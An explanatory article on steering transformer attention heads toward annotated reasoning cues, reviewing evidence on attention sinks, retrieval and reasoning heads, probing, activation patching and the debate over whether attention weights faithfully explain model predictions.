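# Steering attention heads toward annotated reasoning cues, and whether attention shows the reasoning a model uses

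## How attention heads work and why a weight need not equal influence

Attention steering methods push a language model to draw more information from chosen parts of its input. They act on attention heads, small units inside a transformer, the neural network design behind GPT and most other large language models. A head copies information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) to the current one. People or a labelling model first mark the words, facts or steps that the answer depends on. A training loss, or a direct edit to the running model, then shifts some heads' attention towards the marked parts.

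An annotated reasoning cue is a word, span, step or image region that an annotator has marked as a clue to the answer. For example, if the task is to say who received the drink in the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", an annotator would mark "Mary". When annotators highlight a set of input words as the reason for a label, such as "negative review", researchers call the set a rationale. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Just before it produces the answer, three heads in its later layers give the right name an average of 0.59 of their attention, out of a possible 1.

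Most steering methods try to make such heads attend even more to the clue in cases where the model gets the answer wrong. These methods assume that a weight like 0.59 means the model is using the clue, which researchers have disputed since 2019.

### Queries, keys and values

A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Each layer takes its input from these vectors and adds its result back to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call these running vectors the residual stream. Attention layers, each with several heads working in parallel, alternate with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which transform each token's vector separately. Only attention moves information between tokens.

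Each head has four matrices of learned numbers, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Multiplying the current token's vector xᵢ by W_Q gives a query, qᵢ. For every token j up to that point, multiplying its vector xⱼ by W_K gives a key, kⱼ, and multiplying it by W_V gives a value. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, which comes out large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. It divides this by √d, where d is the number of entries in the query, and puts the resulting scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total:

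αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₙ exp(qᵢ·kₙ / √d)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, the share of its attention, between 0 and 1, that the head gives to token j when processing token i. The weights at each position i sum to 1. The attention mass on a set of tokens, such as a marked phrase, is the sum of their weights.

The head then averages the values, using the weights, and the output matrix W_O converts the average into a vector that fits the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote this as a single sum (constant terms left out):

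oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(xⱼ) = xⱼ W_V W_O

In the formula, queries and keys determine where the head attends, while the value and output matrices determine what it passes on from there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention weight, then run again with those weights frozen. In their simplified models, which have no MLP layers, the output of the frozen run is a linear function of the input tokens, and the attention weights serve only as multipliers. Editing the attention weights in one layer of a trained model therefore changes the multipliers in that layer but leaves f(xⱼ) unchanged.

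### Weight times value

Suppose a head, at the last token of a question, gives weight 0.70 to the first token of the text, 0.20 to the annotated cue and 0.10 to a filler word. Suppose the vectors f(xⱼ) for these tokens have lengths 0.1, 3.0 and 1.0, respectively. Each token adds its weight times its vector to the output, so the three contributions have lengths 0.07, 0.60 and 0.10.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Size of contribution |
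|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Cue | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Filler word | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The first token has the smallest effect of all, although a plot of the weights would show that the head puts the most weight on it. The cue has less than a third of the first token's weight but more than eight times its effect.

The same arithmetic applies to steering. Adding 0.69 to a token's score before the softmax doubles its exponential. Doing this for the cue raises its weight from 0.20 to 0.33 and its contribution from 0.60 to 1.00. Doing it for the first token instead raises that token's weight to 0.82, but its contribution only rises from 0.07 to 0.08, while the cue's contribution drops to 0.35. The same increase in score can therefore strengthen or reduce the head's output, and the weights alone aren't enough to predict which will happen.

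Length is still only part of it, because vectors have directions. If all three vectors in the example point the same way, the head's output has length 0.77. If the filler word's vector points the opposite way, the output shrinks to 0.57. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine the three factors in one measure:

cᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × (‖f(xⱼ)‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, f(xⱼ))

The double bars denote length, and the cosine is 1 when the token's vector points in the same direction as the output, 0 when it is at right angles and −1 when it points in the opposite direction. The contributions sum to 1, and a token that opposes the output has a negative share. In an extreme case of the effect of direction, Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the names much as the three helpful heads do but lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Making those two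 heads attend more to "Mary" should make "Mary" less likely.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured vector lengths in BERT, a 2018 Google model that processes a whole passage at once, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. For most tokens the lengths varied modestly, typically between 0.78 and 1.22 times a head's average. BERT gives very large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a paragraph, but weight and length were negatively correlated for that token, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancel. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. This explains an earlier finding by Clark and colleagues, cited in the paper, that changing the size of the weights on the separator hardly affected BERT's predictions. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their weights were not systematically lower.

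In Llama-3.1-8B, a more recent model, the gap is wider. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the weight alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution for tokens after the first. Including length raised the figure to 58%, and including direction instead of length raised it to 83%. For the first token, the weight alone explained 8%. They also compared four measures of token importance on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each measure, they set the values of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the model then predicted text. Raw attention weights were the worst of the four at identifying important tokens. Their own measure was the best, but it covers only a token's share in one layer's output, and later layers may still ignore that output.

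### Attention sinks

The first token in the worked example has a name in the literature. An attention sink is a token, often the first, that receives much attention while contributing little to the output; the term comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). Sinks are everywhere. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having one if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention on average. By that count 99% of heads in the base version of Llama 3 8B have a sink, as do 97% in Mistral-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL. Feeding Llama 3 a string of random tokens still left the figure at 91%. In a typical prompt to Llama 405B, almost 80% of all attention goes to the first token, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

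The usual explanation for attention sinks is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no earlier token holds anything useful, so the head learns to put the surplus where it has little effect. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's key vector is short but gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Its value vector is also short, so attending to it adds little to the head's output. When Gu and colleagues trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with an attention function whose weights need not sum to 1, no sinks appeared.

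Barbero and colleagues found that one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model, attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and to the starting token otherwise. In the passage they plotted, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the starting token has the shortest, so the head adds little to its output when it attends to the starting token.

Anyone measuring attention to a cue must decide whether to count the sink. A head with 0.90 of its attention on the sink and 0.05 on the cue gives the cue little of its total attention, but half of what remains outside the sink. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) leaves sinks out of its census of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B and finds that a third of the heads carry half of the remaining attention. Sinks also complicate steering. Raising a cue's weight often means taking weight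 from the sink, which activates a head that was idle for that input, and the head's output may not help.

The sink contributes little, but it does affect the model's predictions. The Mistral census describes its value as innocuous, and the short vectors fit that description. But when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B that show sinks, the model's predictions got steadily worse. They suggest that the sink's vector, which points slightly against those of the other tokens, cancels the drift that builds up from many small, irrelevant weights.

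A large weight on one token can also reflect either of two different computations. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, trained small networks in which both produced the same vertical stripe on an attention map. In one, the head attends to a token with a near-zero value and so passes on almost nothing. In the other, the token has a full-sized value, and the head broadcasts shared information from it to every position. Their evidence that both occur in large trained models comes from vision transformers, which process images rather than text. In those models, zeroing the value of the first kind of token barely changed the final representations, while zeroing the value of the second kind changed them substantially. The two are hard to tell apart without looking at the values.

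Newer designs change the total attention a head distributes. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Qiu and colleagues cut the attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% by adding a small gate to each head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that OpenAI's GPT-OSS models add a learned term to the softmax denominator, so the weights on real tokens can sum to less than 1. That paper presents the change as eliminating the sink, but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found first-token sinks in GPT-OSS 20B, mainly in its middle layers. Because of such design differences, a weight of 0.20 in one family of models is not directly comparable with 0.20 in another.

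### Mixing, spare heads and routes around attention

After the first layer, the vector at a token's position also contains information that earlier heads copied from other positions. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, made this point about recurrent networks, an older design in which the state at each word carries information from the whole sentence. An attention weight on that state therefore applies to the word in its context. In a transformer that generates text from left to right, the vector at a position can hold information from that token and any before it.

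Researchers have traced the Mary and John sentence through the model step by step. The heads that attend to "Mary" do so because four other heads steer them away from "John". Those four put about half of their attention on the second "John", but they mostly pass on the position of the first "John", which they don't attend to directly, so a map of their attention would lead a reader to the wrong token. Still earlier heads had compared the two occurrences and stored the first one's position at the second. Wang and colleagues checked this by giving the earlier heads false position information. This reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by at least 88% of the reduction they saw when they corrupted the four later heads themselves.

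Sinks limit this mixing to some extent. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through the layers. It spread much further when they removed the special token at the start of the text. Even with sinks, a cue's information may be spread across several positions by the later layers, so a head steered to the cue's original position may pick up only part of it, along with other information.

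A weight can also overstate a head's importance because other heads may be able to do the same job. After identifying the three heads that copy "Mary" to the output, Wang and colleagues disabled all three at once and expected the model to fail. The gap between its scores for "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), 2019 work by Michel and colleagues and by Voita and colleagues found more broadly that researchers could remove most heads from the models of the time without a collapse in performance, and that the heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the important ones.

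Some of the computation bypasses attention. A token's own vector can pass directly through the residual stream to the output. This path is enough for a model to learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", an example from Elhage and colleagues. MLP layers also change every vector between one attention layer and the next, and attention maps don't show what they do. In GPT-2 small, disabling any single MLP layer after the first left performance on the Mary and John task mostly intact, but disabling all of them together made the model unable to do the task.

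Attention weights can still be informative. For the three copying heads, the correlation between the weight on a name and how strongly the head wrote that name into the output was above 0.81 across 500 samples. These heads also copy names in general. In a separate test, the input name was among each head's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The attention weight is a good guide to what these heads do on this task, but Wang and colleagues knew that only after examining the heads' outputs.

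### Plausible and faithful explanations

An attention map that highlights "Mary" is easy to accept as an explanation of the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which reflect what caused the output. An explanation can be one without the other, and the paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when decisions have legal consequences.

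This distinction matters for steering. A rationale records which words people consider important, so a head trained to match rationales will produce maps that people find sensible, but the maps might not become more faithful. The 2020 paper raises the same problem about a text generator trained on human-written explanations. The training makes its explanations convincing but doesn't guarantee that they describe the model's reasoning.

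Faithfulness is harder to test than to define because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare it with the explanation. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as removing the supposedly important words and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

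### Three claims and how to test them

Studies of attention to cues often conflate three claims: that a head attends to the cue, that the cue changes the answer, and that the change passes through that head. A head can attend to a cue that has no effect on the answer, and even when the cue does change the answer, the effect can pass through other parts of the model.

Reading the weights shows whether a head attends to the cue, without any intervention. Interpreting a weight still requires a sensible comparison, because 0.59 means something different in a ten-word sentence than in a long document.

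A researcher can test whether a cue changes the answer without examining the model's internals, for example by replacing "Mary" with "Alice" and checking whether the answer becomes "Alice". Deleting the word also works, but the model may then respond to the broken grammar. The answer can also depend on words that no annotator would mark. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they inserted an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The model finds the answer partly by detecting which name has occurred twice, so the repeated "John" matters as much as the cue.

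Testing whether the change passes through a particular head requires intervening inside the model. Ablation means removing a head, token or connection and measuring how the output changes. The simplest version sets the head's output to zero, but later layers may rely on the head's usual output, so zeroing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the cue. Mean ablation instead substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference texts. This removes information that varies across the texts, such as which name appears, and keeps information that stays constant, such as the fact that it is a name. If the answer gets worse, the head was contributing something the model needed, but the result doesn't show what, because ablation removes information from the cue along with information from elsewhere.

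Activation patching is more selective. It copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which values change the output. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one saved value pasted into the matching place. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the pasted value contained information that distinguishes the two landmarks. To test a cue, the researcher would use two prompts that name different people and paste in one head's output.

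The direction of the copying affects what the result means. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two tests. Pasting a value from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Pasting a corrupted value into a correct run tests whether the original was necessary. These tests can disagree. If a computation needs two heads together, restoring only one achieves nothing, so the sufficiency test misses both. The necessity test misses both when either head is enough on its own, because corrupting one changes nothing. Backup heads create this second problem. In one study the paper cites, they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original head was still detectable but looked much less important than it was.

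Even a clear patching result does not show that the attention weight on the cue caused the effect. A head's output can change because its attention weights changed, because the value at the cue changed, or because earlier layers had spread the new name to other positions. Path patching can separate these causes by sending the altered values only along chosen connections, such as from one head into another head's queries. Wang and colleagues used it to corrupt only what the four upstream heads fed into the copying heads' queries. The copying heads' attention moved from "Mary" towards the first "John", and the model's preference for "Mary" fell with it. This result is much stronger evidence than the 0.59 figure that where these heads attend affects the answer.

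Patching results are specific to the prompts that the researcher compared. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, finds the parts of a model that distinguish the two politicians. It misses any part that only detects that the answer should be a country, even if the model depends heavily on that part, because it behaves identically in both runs.

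## Observational studies that find heads tracking annotated reasoning

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, and researchers must decide which ones to steer towards a cue. The usual approach, head localisation, ranks every head by how well it tracks an annotation and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Researchers can rank heads by adding up the attention each one gives to annotated tokens, or by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts an annotated label from a head's output.

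Both methods rank heads by reading the model's internal values without changing them, so the rankings are observational. Most of the studies that introduced these methods also disabled the top-ranked heads afterwards as a check.

### Scoring attention on marked tokens

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, ranked heads by how often they copy. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. One needle recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. While the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if its largest attention weight falls on a token inside the needle and that token is the one the model is writing. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies:

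retrieval score(h) = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

Here k is the set of tokens in the needle and g_h is the set that head h copied. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 of these tests on each model, using three needles, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and 10 needle positions. They called any head with an average score above 0.1 a retrieval head. Only 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold in models from four families, and 45% to 73% scored zero. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads brought every model's score on the needle test below 50%, while disabling random heads lowered it much less. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink.

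The retrieval score only rewards word-for-word copying. A head that finds the right passage scores nothing if the model then paraphrases it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measured attention while the model reads the question. The prompt contains a set of documents followed by a question q, and annotators have marked the documents D* that hold the relevant information (the gold documents). Their QRScore is:

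QRScore_h(q) = (1/|q|) Σ_{d∈D*} Σ_{s∈q} Σ_{t∈d} A_h(s→t)

A_h(s→t) is the attention weight that head h gives to document token t when processing question token s. The QRScore is therefore the head's total attention to the gold documents, averaged over the question's tokens. If a question has four tokens, and a head gives the gold document 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10 of its attention at those tokens, its QRScore is 0.25.

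Zhang, Yin and colleagues averaged this over a set of questions. In models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, they kept the top 16 heads, about 1% to 2% of the total. Seventy examples from LongMemEval, a test of memory over long chat histories, were enough to find these heads. The method requires labels showing which passages are relevant, but it doesn't require the answers to the questions.

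In Llama-3.1-8B, the two scores share only 8 of their top 32 heads. Disabling the QRScore heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Disabling the copying heads had much less effect, even though the needle test was used to find them. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues ranked LongMemEval passages by the QRScore heads' attention, the top 10 contained 91.8% of the relevant passages, compared with 85.3% for an earlier method that used every head.

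A high score doesn't mean the model gets the answer right. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to follow a path through a list of links, where each point on the path has exactly one onward link. As the list grew, the model's accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. The QRScore heads still ranked the correct link in their top 5% at most steps, but the attention mass they gave it fell sharply. Reporting only the ranking would make these heads look reliable throughout, so it helps to report the mass as well.

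Other researchers have localised what they call Key-Focus Heads, localization heads and reasoning-focus heads, each for a different purpose.

### Probing heads for reasoning functions

In an early study, *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 to find the k-th smallest of 16 numbers. They described the task as a tree, with the k smallest numbers as leaves and the answer as the root. They then used a probe to predict which numbers were among the k smallest, and then which of those was the answer, from the attention weights the last token gave to each number, averaged over the heads in each layer.

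Scores were scaled so that 0 meant no better than a randomly initialised model and 100 meant perfect. For k between 2 and 8, the fine-tuned model scored 77 to 94 on the first task and 88 to 98 on the second. GPT-2 without fine-tuning, which couldn't solve the problem, scored at most 26 on the first and 21 on the second. The attention of a small model trained for one artificial task clearly contained the tree, but the probe couldn't identify which heads were responsible because it used attention averaged over heads.

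Later studies instead probe each head's output, which can show what the head passes on but not where it was attending.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this purpose, CogQA, in *Cognitive Mirrors*. They took 750 questions from five reasoning benchmarks and had GPT-4o split each into simpler subquestions. Each subquestion got one of eight labels: retrieval, knowledge recall, semantic understanding, syntactic understanding, mathematical calculation, logical reasoning, inference or decision-making. Three annotators then removed incoherent examples and corrected labels, leaving 570 questions and 3,402 subquestions.

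As a model answered each subquestion, Ma and colleagues recorded every head's output at the five most important tokens of the answer, which another language model had chosen, and averaged them. They trained a small neural network to predict the label from these averages. To rank the heads for a function c, they computed:

I_j(c) = average of (∂ŷ_c / ∂x_j) · x_j

Here x_j is the input from head j and ŷ_c is the probe's score for function c. A head ranks highly if the probe relies on it to recognise the function. The derivative runs through the probe, not the language model, so it can't show whether the language model also relies on that head.

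Ma and colleagues describe the important heads as sparse, but how sparse depends on the cutoff. They report that inference had the smallest share of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, at 3.42%, under a fixed importance threshold. When they instead set the cutoff where the importance curve flattens, inference had 139 heads, or 14% of the model, while mathematical calculation had only 59.

They then scaled the selected heads' outputs down to near zero and compared the model's new answers with its original ones. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that stayed similar.

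| Function tested | Random heads disabled | Selected heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 84.7% | 8.2% |
| Knowledge recall | 83.8% | 38.4% |
| Mathematical calculation | 83.1% | 66.2% |
| Logical reasoning | 54.7% | 4.7% |
| Decision-making | 90.9% | 4.6% |

The gaps are mostly large, so the probe found heads that the model depends on. There is less evidence that each set of heads serves the function it is named after. Disabling the retrieval heads left 33.3% of knowledge-recall answers similar, slightly fewer than disabling the recall heads did. On a second measure of answer quality, however, disabling the recall heads did more damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling the mathematics heads harmed mathematics performance less than disabling random heads.

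Ma and colleagues also tried boosting heads. For each head, they subtracted its average output on wrongly answered examples from its average on correctly answered ones, and added a multiple of the difference while the model ran. This method, called activation steering, leaves the head's own attention weights unchanged. On 49 questions about short passages, accuracy rose from 57% to 63% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 51% to 69% in Qwen3-4B. On 100 school mathematics problems, boosting the mathematics heads added at most two correct answers in any of the four models, and boosting the semantic heads did about as well. They report no error bars, and a difference of two answers could easily be chance.

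*Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (2025) applied the same approach to models that process images as well as text, and again found a small set of heads for each function.

### Probing heads for changes of direction

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, used a much simpler annotation. They split DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's chains of thought for 500 mathematics problems into steps at every blank line. They labelled a step non-linear if it contained a keyword such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which often signals that the model is checking its work or trying another approach. They labelled all other steps linear.

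For each head, they trained a separate linear probe on the head's output at the blank line ending each step, to tell the two kinds of step apart. Some probes, mostly in the deeper layers, were more than 85% accurate. Accuracy stayed near chance on randomly chosen tokens.

They next averaged each head's output over the non-linear steps to get a vector v, and replaced the head's output x with x − αv after each step. A positive α discourages non-linear steps and a negative one encourages them. In one example, the model took 17 steps without steering, 12 with a positive α, and 45 with a negative α, and reached the right answer every time. Across 100 problems, steering the top 7% of heads changed the number of steps, while steering the bottom 7% hardly did.

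The final method, CREST, removes the part of each selected head's output that points along v, then restores the output's original magnitude. Its best result was on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72.5% to 90% and cut the length of its reasoning by 37.6%. CREST shortens reasoning more consistently than it improves accuracy. On the AIME 2025 competition, the 7-billion-parameter model used a third fewer tokens with the same accuracy.

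CREST worked best with about 38% of all heads, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a few specialised heads. Zhang, Wu and colleagues chose that figure using AIME problems that also appear in their reported results. The bottom 7% is also a weak control because the best heads are mostly in deeper layers, so the comparison may partly reflect the effect of steering different layers.

### Heads that change roles

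Wu and colleagues had already found that some heads' behavior depends on the input, which a ranking averaged over many examples does not show. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 heads copied part of the needle in every test, but weaker heads copied only certain words or copied only in certain texts.

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked which heads were active at each generated token. They counted a head as active if it met both of Wu and colleagues' conditions for copying. Llama-3.1-8B had about 13 active heads per step on average, but 238 different heads were active at some point. The overlap between consecutive steps (the number of shared heads divided by the number active in either step) averaged 0.28. At that overlap, two steps with 13 active heads each would share about six. In the other four models, the overlap ranged from 0.32 to 0.51.

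Some of this turnover may come from the all-or-nothing score. A head that gives the needle 0.31 of its attention and the sink 0.30 scores 1, but shifting 0.02 from the needle to the sink would drop its score to 0. Lin and colleagues also tried a continuous score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They divided each head's attention to the supporting facts by its total attention, leaving out sinks and the most recent tokens. The highest-scoring heads still changed as the answer progressed.

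Disabling the heads active at each step did far more damage than disabling the same average number of heads from a fixed list. This comparison favours the changing set, because Lin and colleagues let the model produce each token, identified the heads that had just copied it, and then disabled those heads. A fixed list did quite well in their more practical test, where they used five heads to select which parts of the text the model could see. With Llama-3.1-8B, heads predicted afresh at each step gave an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 0.56, compared with 0.51 for a fixed list and about 0.37 for random heads. The fixed list scored higher with Llama-3.2-3B, and the two methods differed by less than 0.02 with the other three models.

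Roles can also move between heads when researchers retrain a model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) found that heads in the middle layers, where Ma and colleagues found most retrieval heads, vary most between training runs that differ only in their random starting point. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token also formed in different places across runs of a small model. Fine-tuning changes much less. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the retrieval scores of a base model and its fine-tuned versions, so a list of heads may well still apply after fine-tuning but not after retraining from scratch.

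A head can also do several jobs in the same model. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on a broad range of text. One head, which earlier work had identified as measuring the width of a line, also linked the pieces of long words and of years, which the model splits into parts such as "1" and "776". In one test prompt, it linked the pieces of years strongly only for years up to 1986.

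Another head was known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the text that activated it most contained such a question. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head finds and copies whatever content the model has marked as relevant, and that choosing answers is one case of this.

Luger and colleagues found a third head that attends from a country to a city outside it. In 98% of 185 sentences listing four of a country's cities and one foreign city, the head attended from the country most to the foreign city. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87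 to 0.08. A score based on marked words would have missed this connection, because no annotator would mark "a".

Luger and colleagues conclude that a head's behaviour on broad data rarely matches what one would infer from a narrow task. They studied only a few heads in detail, so "rarely" is a judgement from these cases and earlier work, not a measured rate.

### Position, wording and chance

An observational study can show that a head's attention or output correlates with an annotation on the data tested, but the head may be responding to something else that correlates with the annotation.

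A high QRScore may reflect the document's position. If the gold document always comes just before the question, any head that attends to recent text will score highly. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by varying the needle's position. When using their heads for search, Zhang, Yin and colleagues subtracted the attention that each passage received when the question was just "N/A". Position also affects methods based on interventions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected one head when the evidence was at the front of the prompt and twelve other heads when it was at the back.

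Word frequency causes a similar problem. Annotators tend to mark names, numbers and technical terms, which are rarer than words like "the", so a head that attends to any rare word will seem to track the annotations. Comparing marked words with unmarked words of similar frequency would help to show whether a head tracks reasoning or just rarity. The keyword labels in the CREST study are especially prone to this kind of error, because a probe can score well by detecting that "Wait" appeared in the step, and testing random tokens doesn't rule that out.

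A correlation with a possible confound also doesn't establish what a head tracks. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) tested a method for finding heads linked to social bias. The method asks a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and labels a response unfair if it picks a group. It then scores heads on their outputs during fair and unfair responses. In Qwen-2.5-7B, these scores correlated at −0.95 with scores based only on response length, so the heads seemed to track length.

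Alam then asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or in detail. Among the brief answers, length explained 1% of the variation in the heads' score. Across all four prompts in the experiment, the choice of prompt explained 64%. The brief answers labeled unfair always named a group and those labeled fair almost never did, so Alam could not determine from further analysis of them whether the heads responded to bias or to the name of a group.

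When researchers test hundreds of heads at once, some can appear to track the annotation by chance. With 1,024 heads and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 51 would pass even if none had any connection to the annotation. Picking the best head also exaggerates its score. If 1,024 independent probes guessed at random between two equally common labels on 100 test examples, the best would be right about 66% of the time. Researchers can guard against this by choosing heads on one set of examples and measuring them on another. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) did this for GPT-2 small's 144 heads. It ranked them by the effect of disabling each one, and the rankings from the two sets had a correlation of 0.974.

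Chance alone is unlikely to explain 85% probe accuracy on a large set of steps. A harder problem is that probes can find real patterns that have nothing to do with what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to social scenes in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar test on a BERT model with random weights, in which a probe still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. This was possible because the untrained model's internal values still depended on the words in each review. The paper recommends comparing results with the same analysis of a randomised copy of the model, much as Hou and colleagues did in 2023.

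A model may learn to represent information that plays no part in its answer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) probed whole layers of models trained on both images and text. Probes of one model, BAGEL, were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer, but changing the model's internal values along the directions the probes found didn't produce the selective effect the researchers were looking for.

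## Intervention studies of whether attention weights match what changes the answer

A more direct way to test whether an attention weight matters is to change it and see whether the answer changes. In 2019, two groups ran this test on trained text classifiers, and a third group disputed the first group's conclusions.

### The 2019 dispute

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, on tasks that included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital records. A single attention layer averaged the network's states across words, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing it should change the prediction.

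Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One is how the output changes when the word is deleted. The other, the gradient, estimates how much the output would change if the word changed slightly while the attention weights stayed fixed. Jain and Wallace scored agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and the gradient was 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about baseball or hockey. The deletion and gradient measures generally agreed better with each other than with attention. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the τ between attention and the gradient rose to about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that much of the disagreement arose because an LSTM's state at one word also carries information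 from the others.

For the second test, they shuffled the weights at random. In one negative review, where the model attended strongly to "waste", shuffling changed the output by a median of just 0.006. They also searched for the most different weights α̃ that would leave the prediction ŷ almost unchanged:

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of attention weights are, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. For many texts, the search found alternative weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum. For the negative review, it found weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same prediction. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Moving attention off a few words in those records changed the prediction, probably because those words settle the case.

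Such alternatives are easy to find partly because the prediction in a two-class model of this kind depends on one number, Σ αₜsₜ, where sₜ is the score the final layer would give to word t's state alone. An average film review in the dataset has 179 tokens. The weights must sum to 1, so 178 of them can vary independently, and keeping the prediction fixed removes only one more degree of freedom. If the LSTM has already spread the evidence for "negative" across all the states, the scores are nearly equal and almost any weights give nearly the same prediction. The shuffling result therefore shows that the classifier often doesn't need its particular weights, but the highly weighted words may still have influenced the prediction earlier, inside the LSTM.

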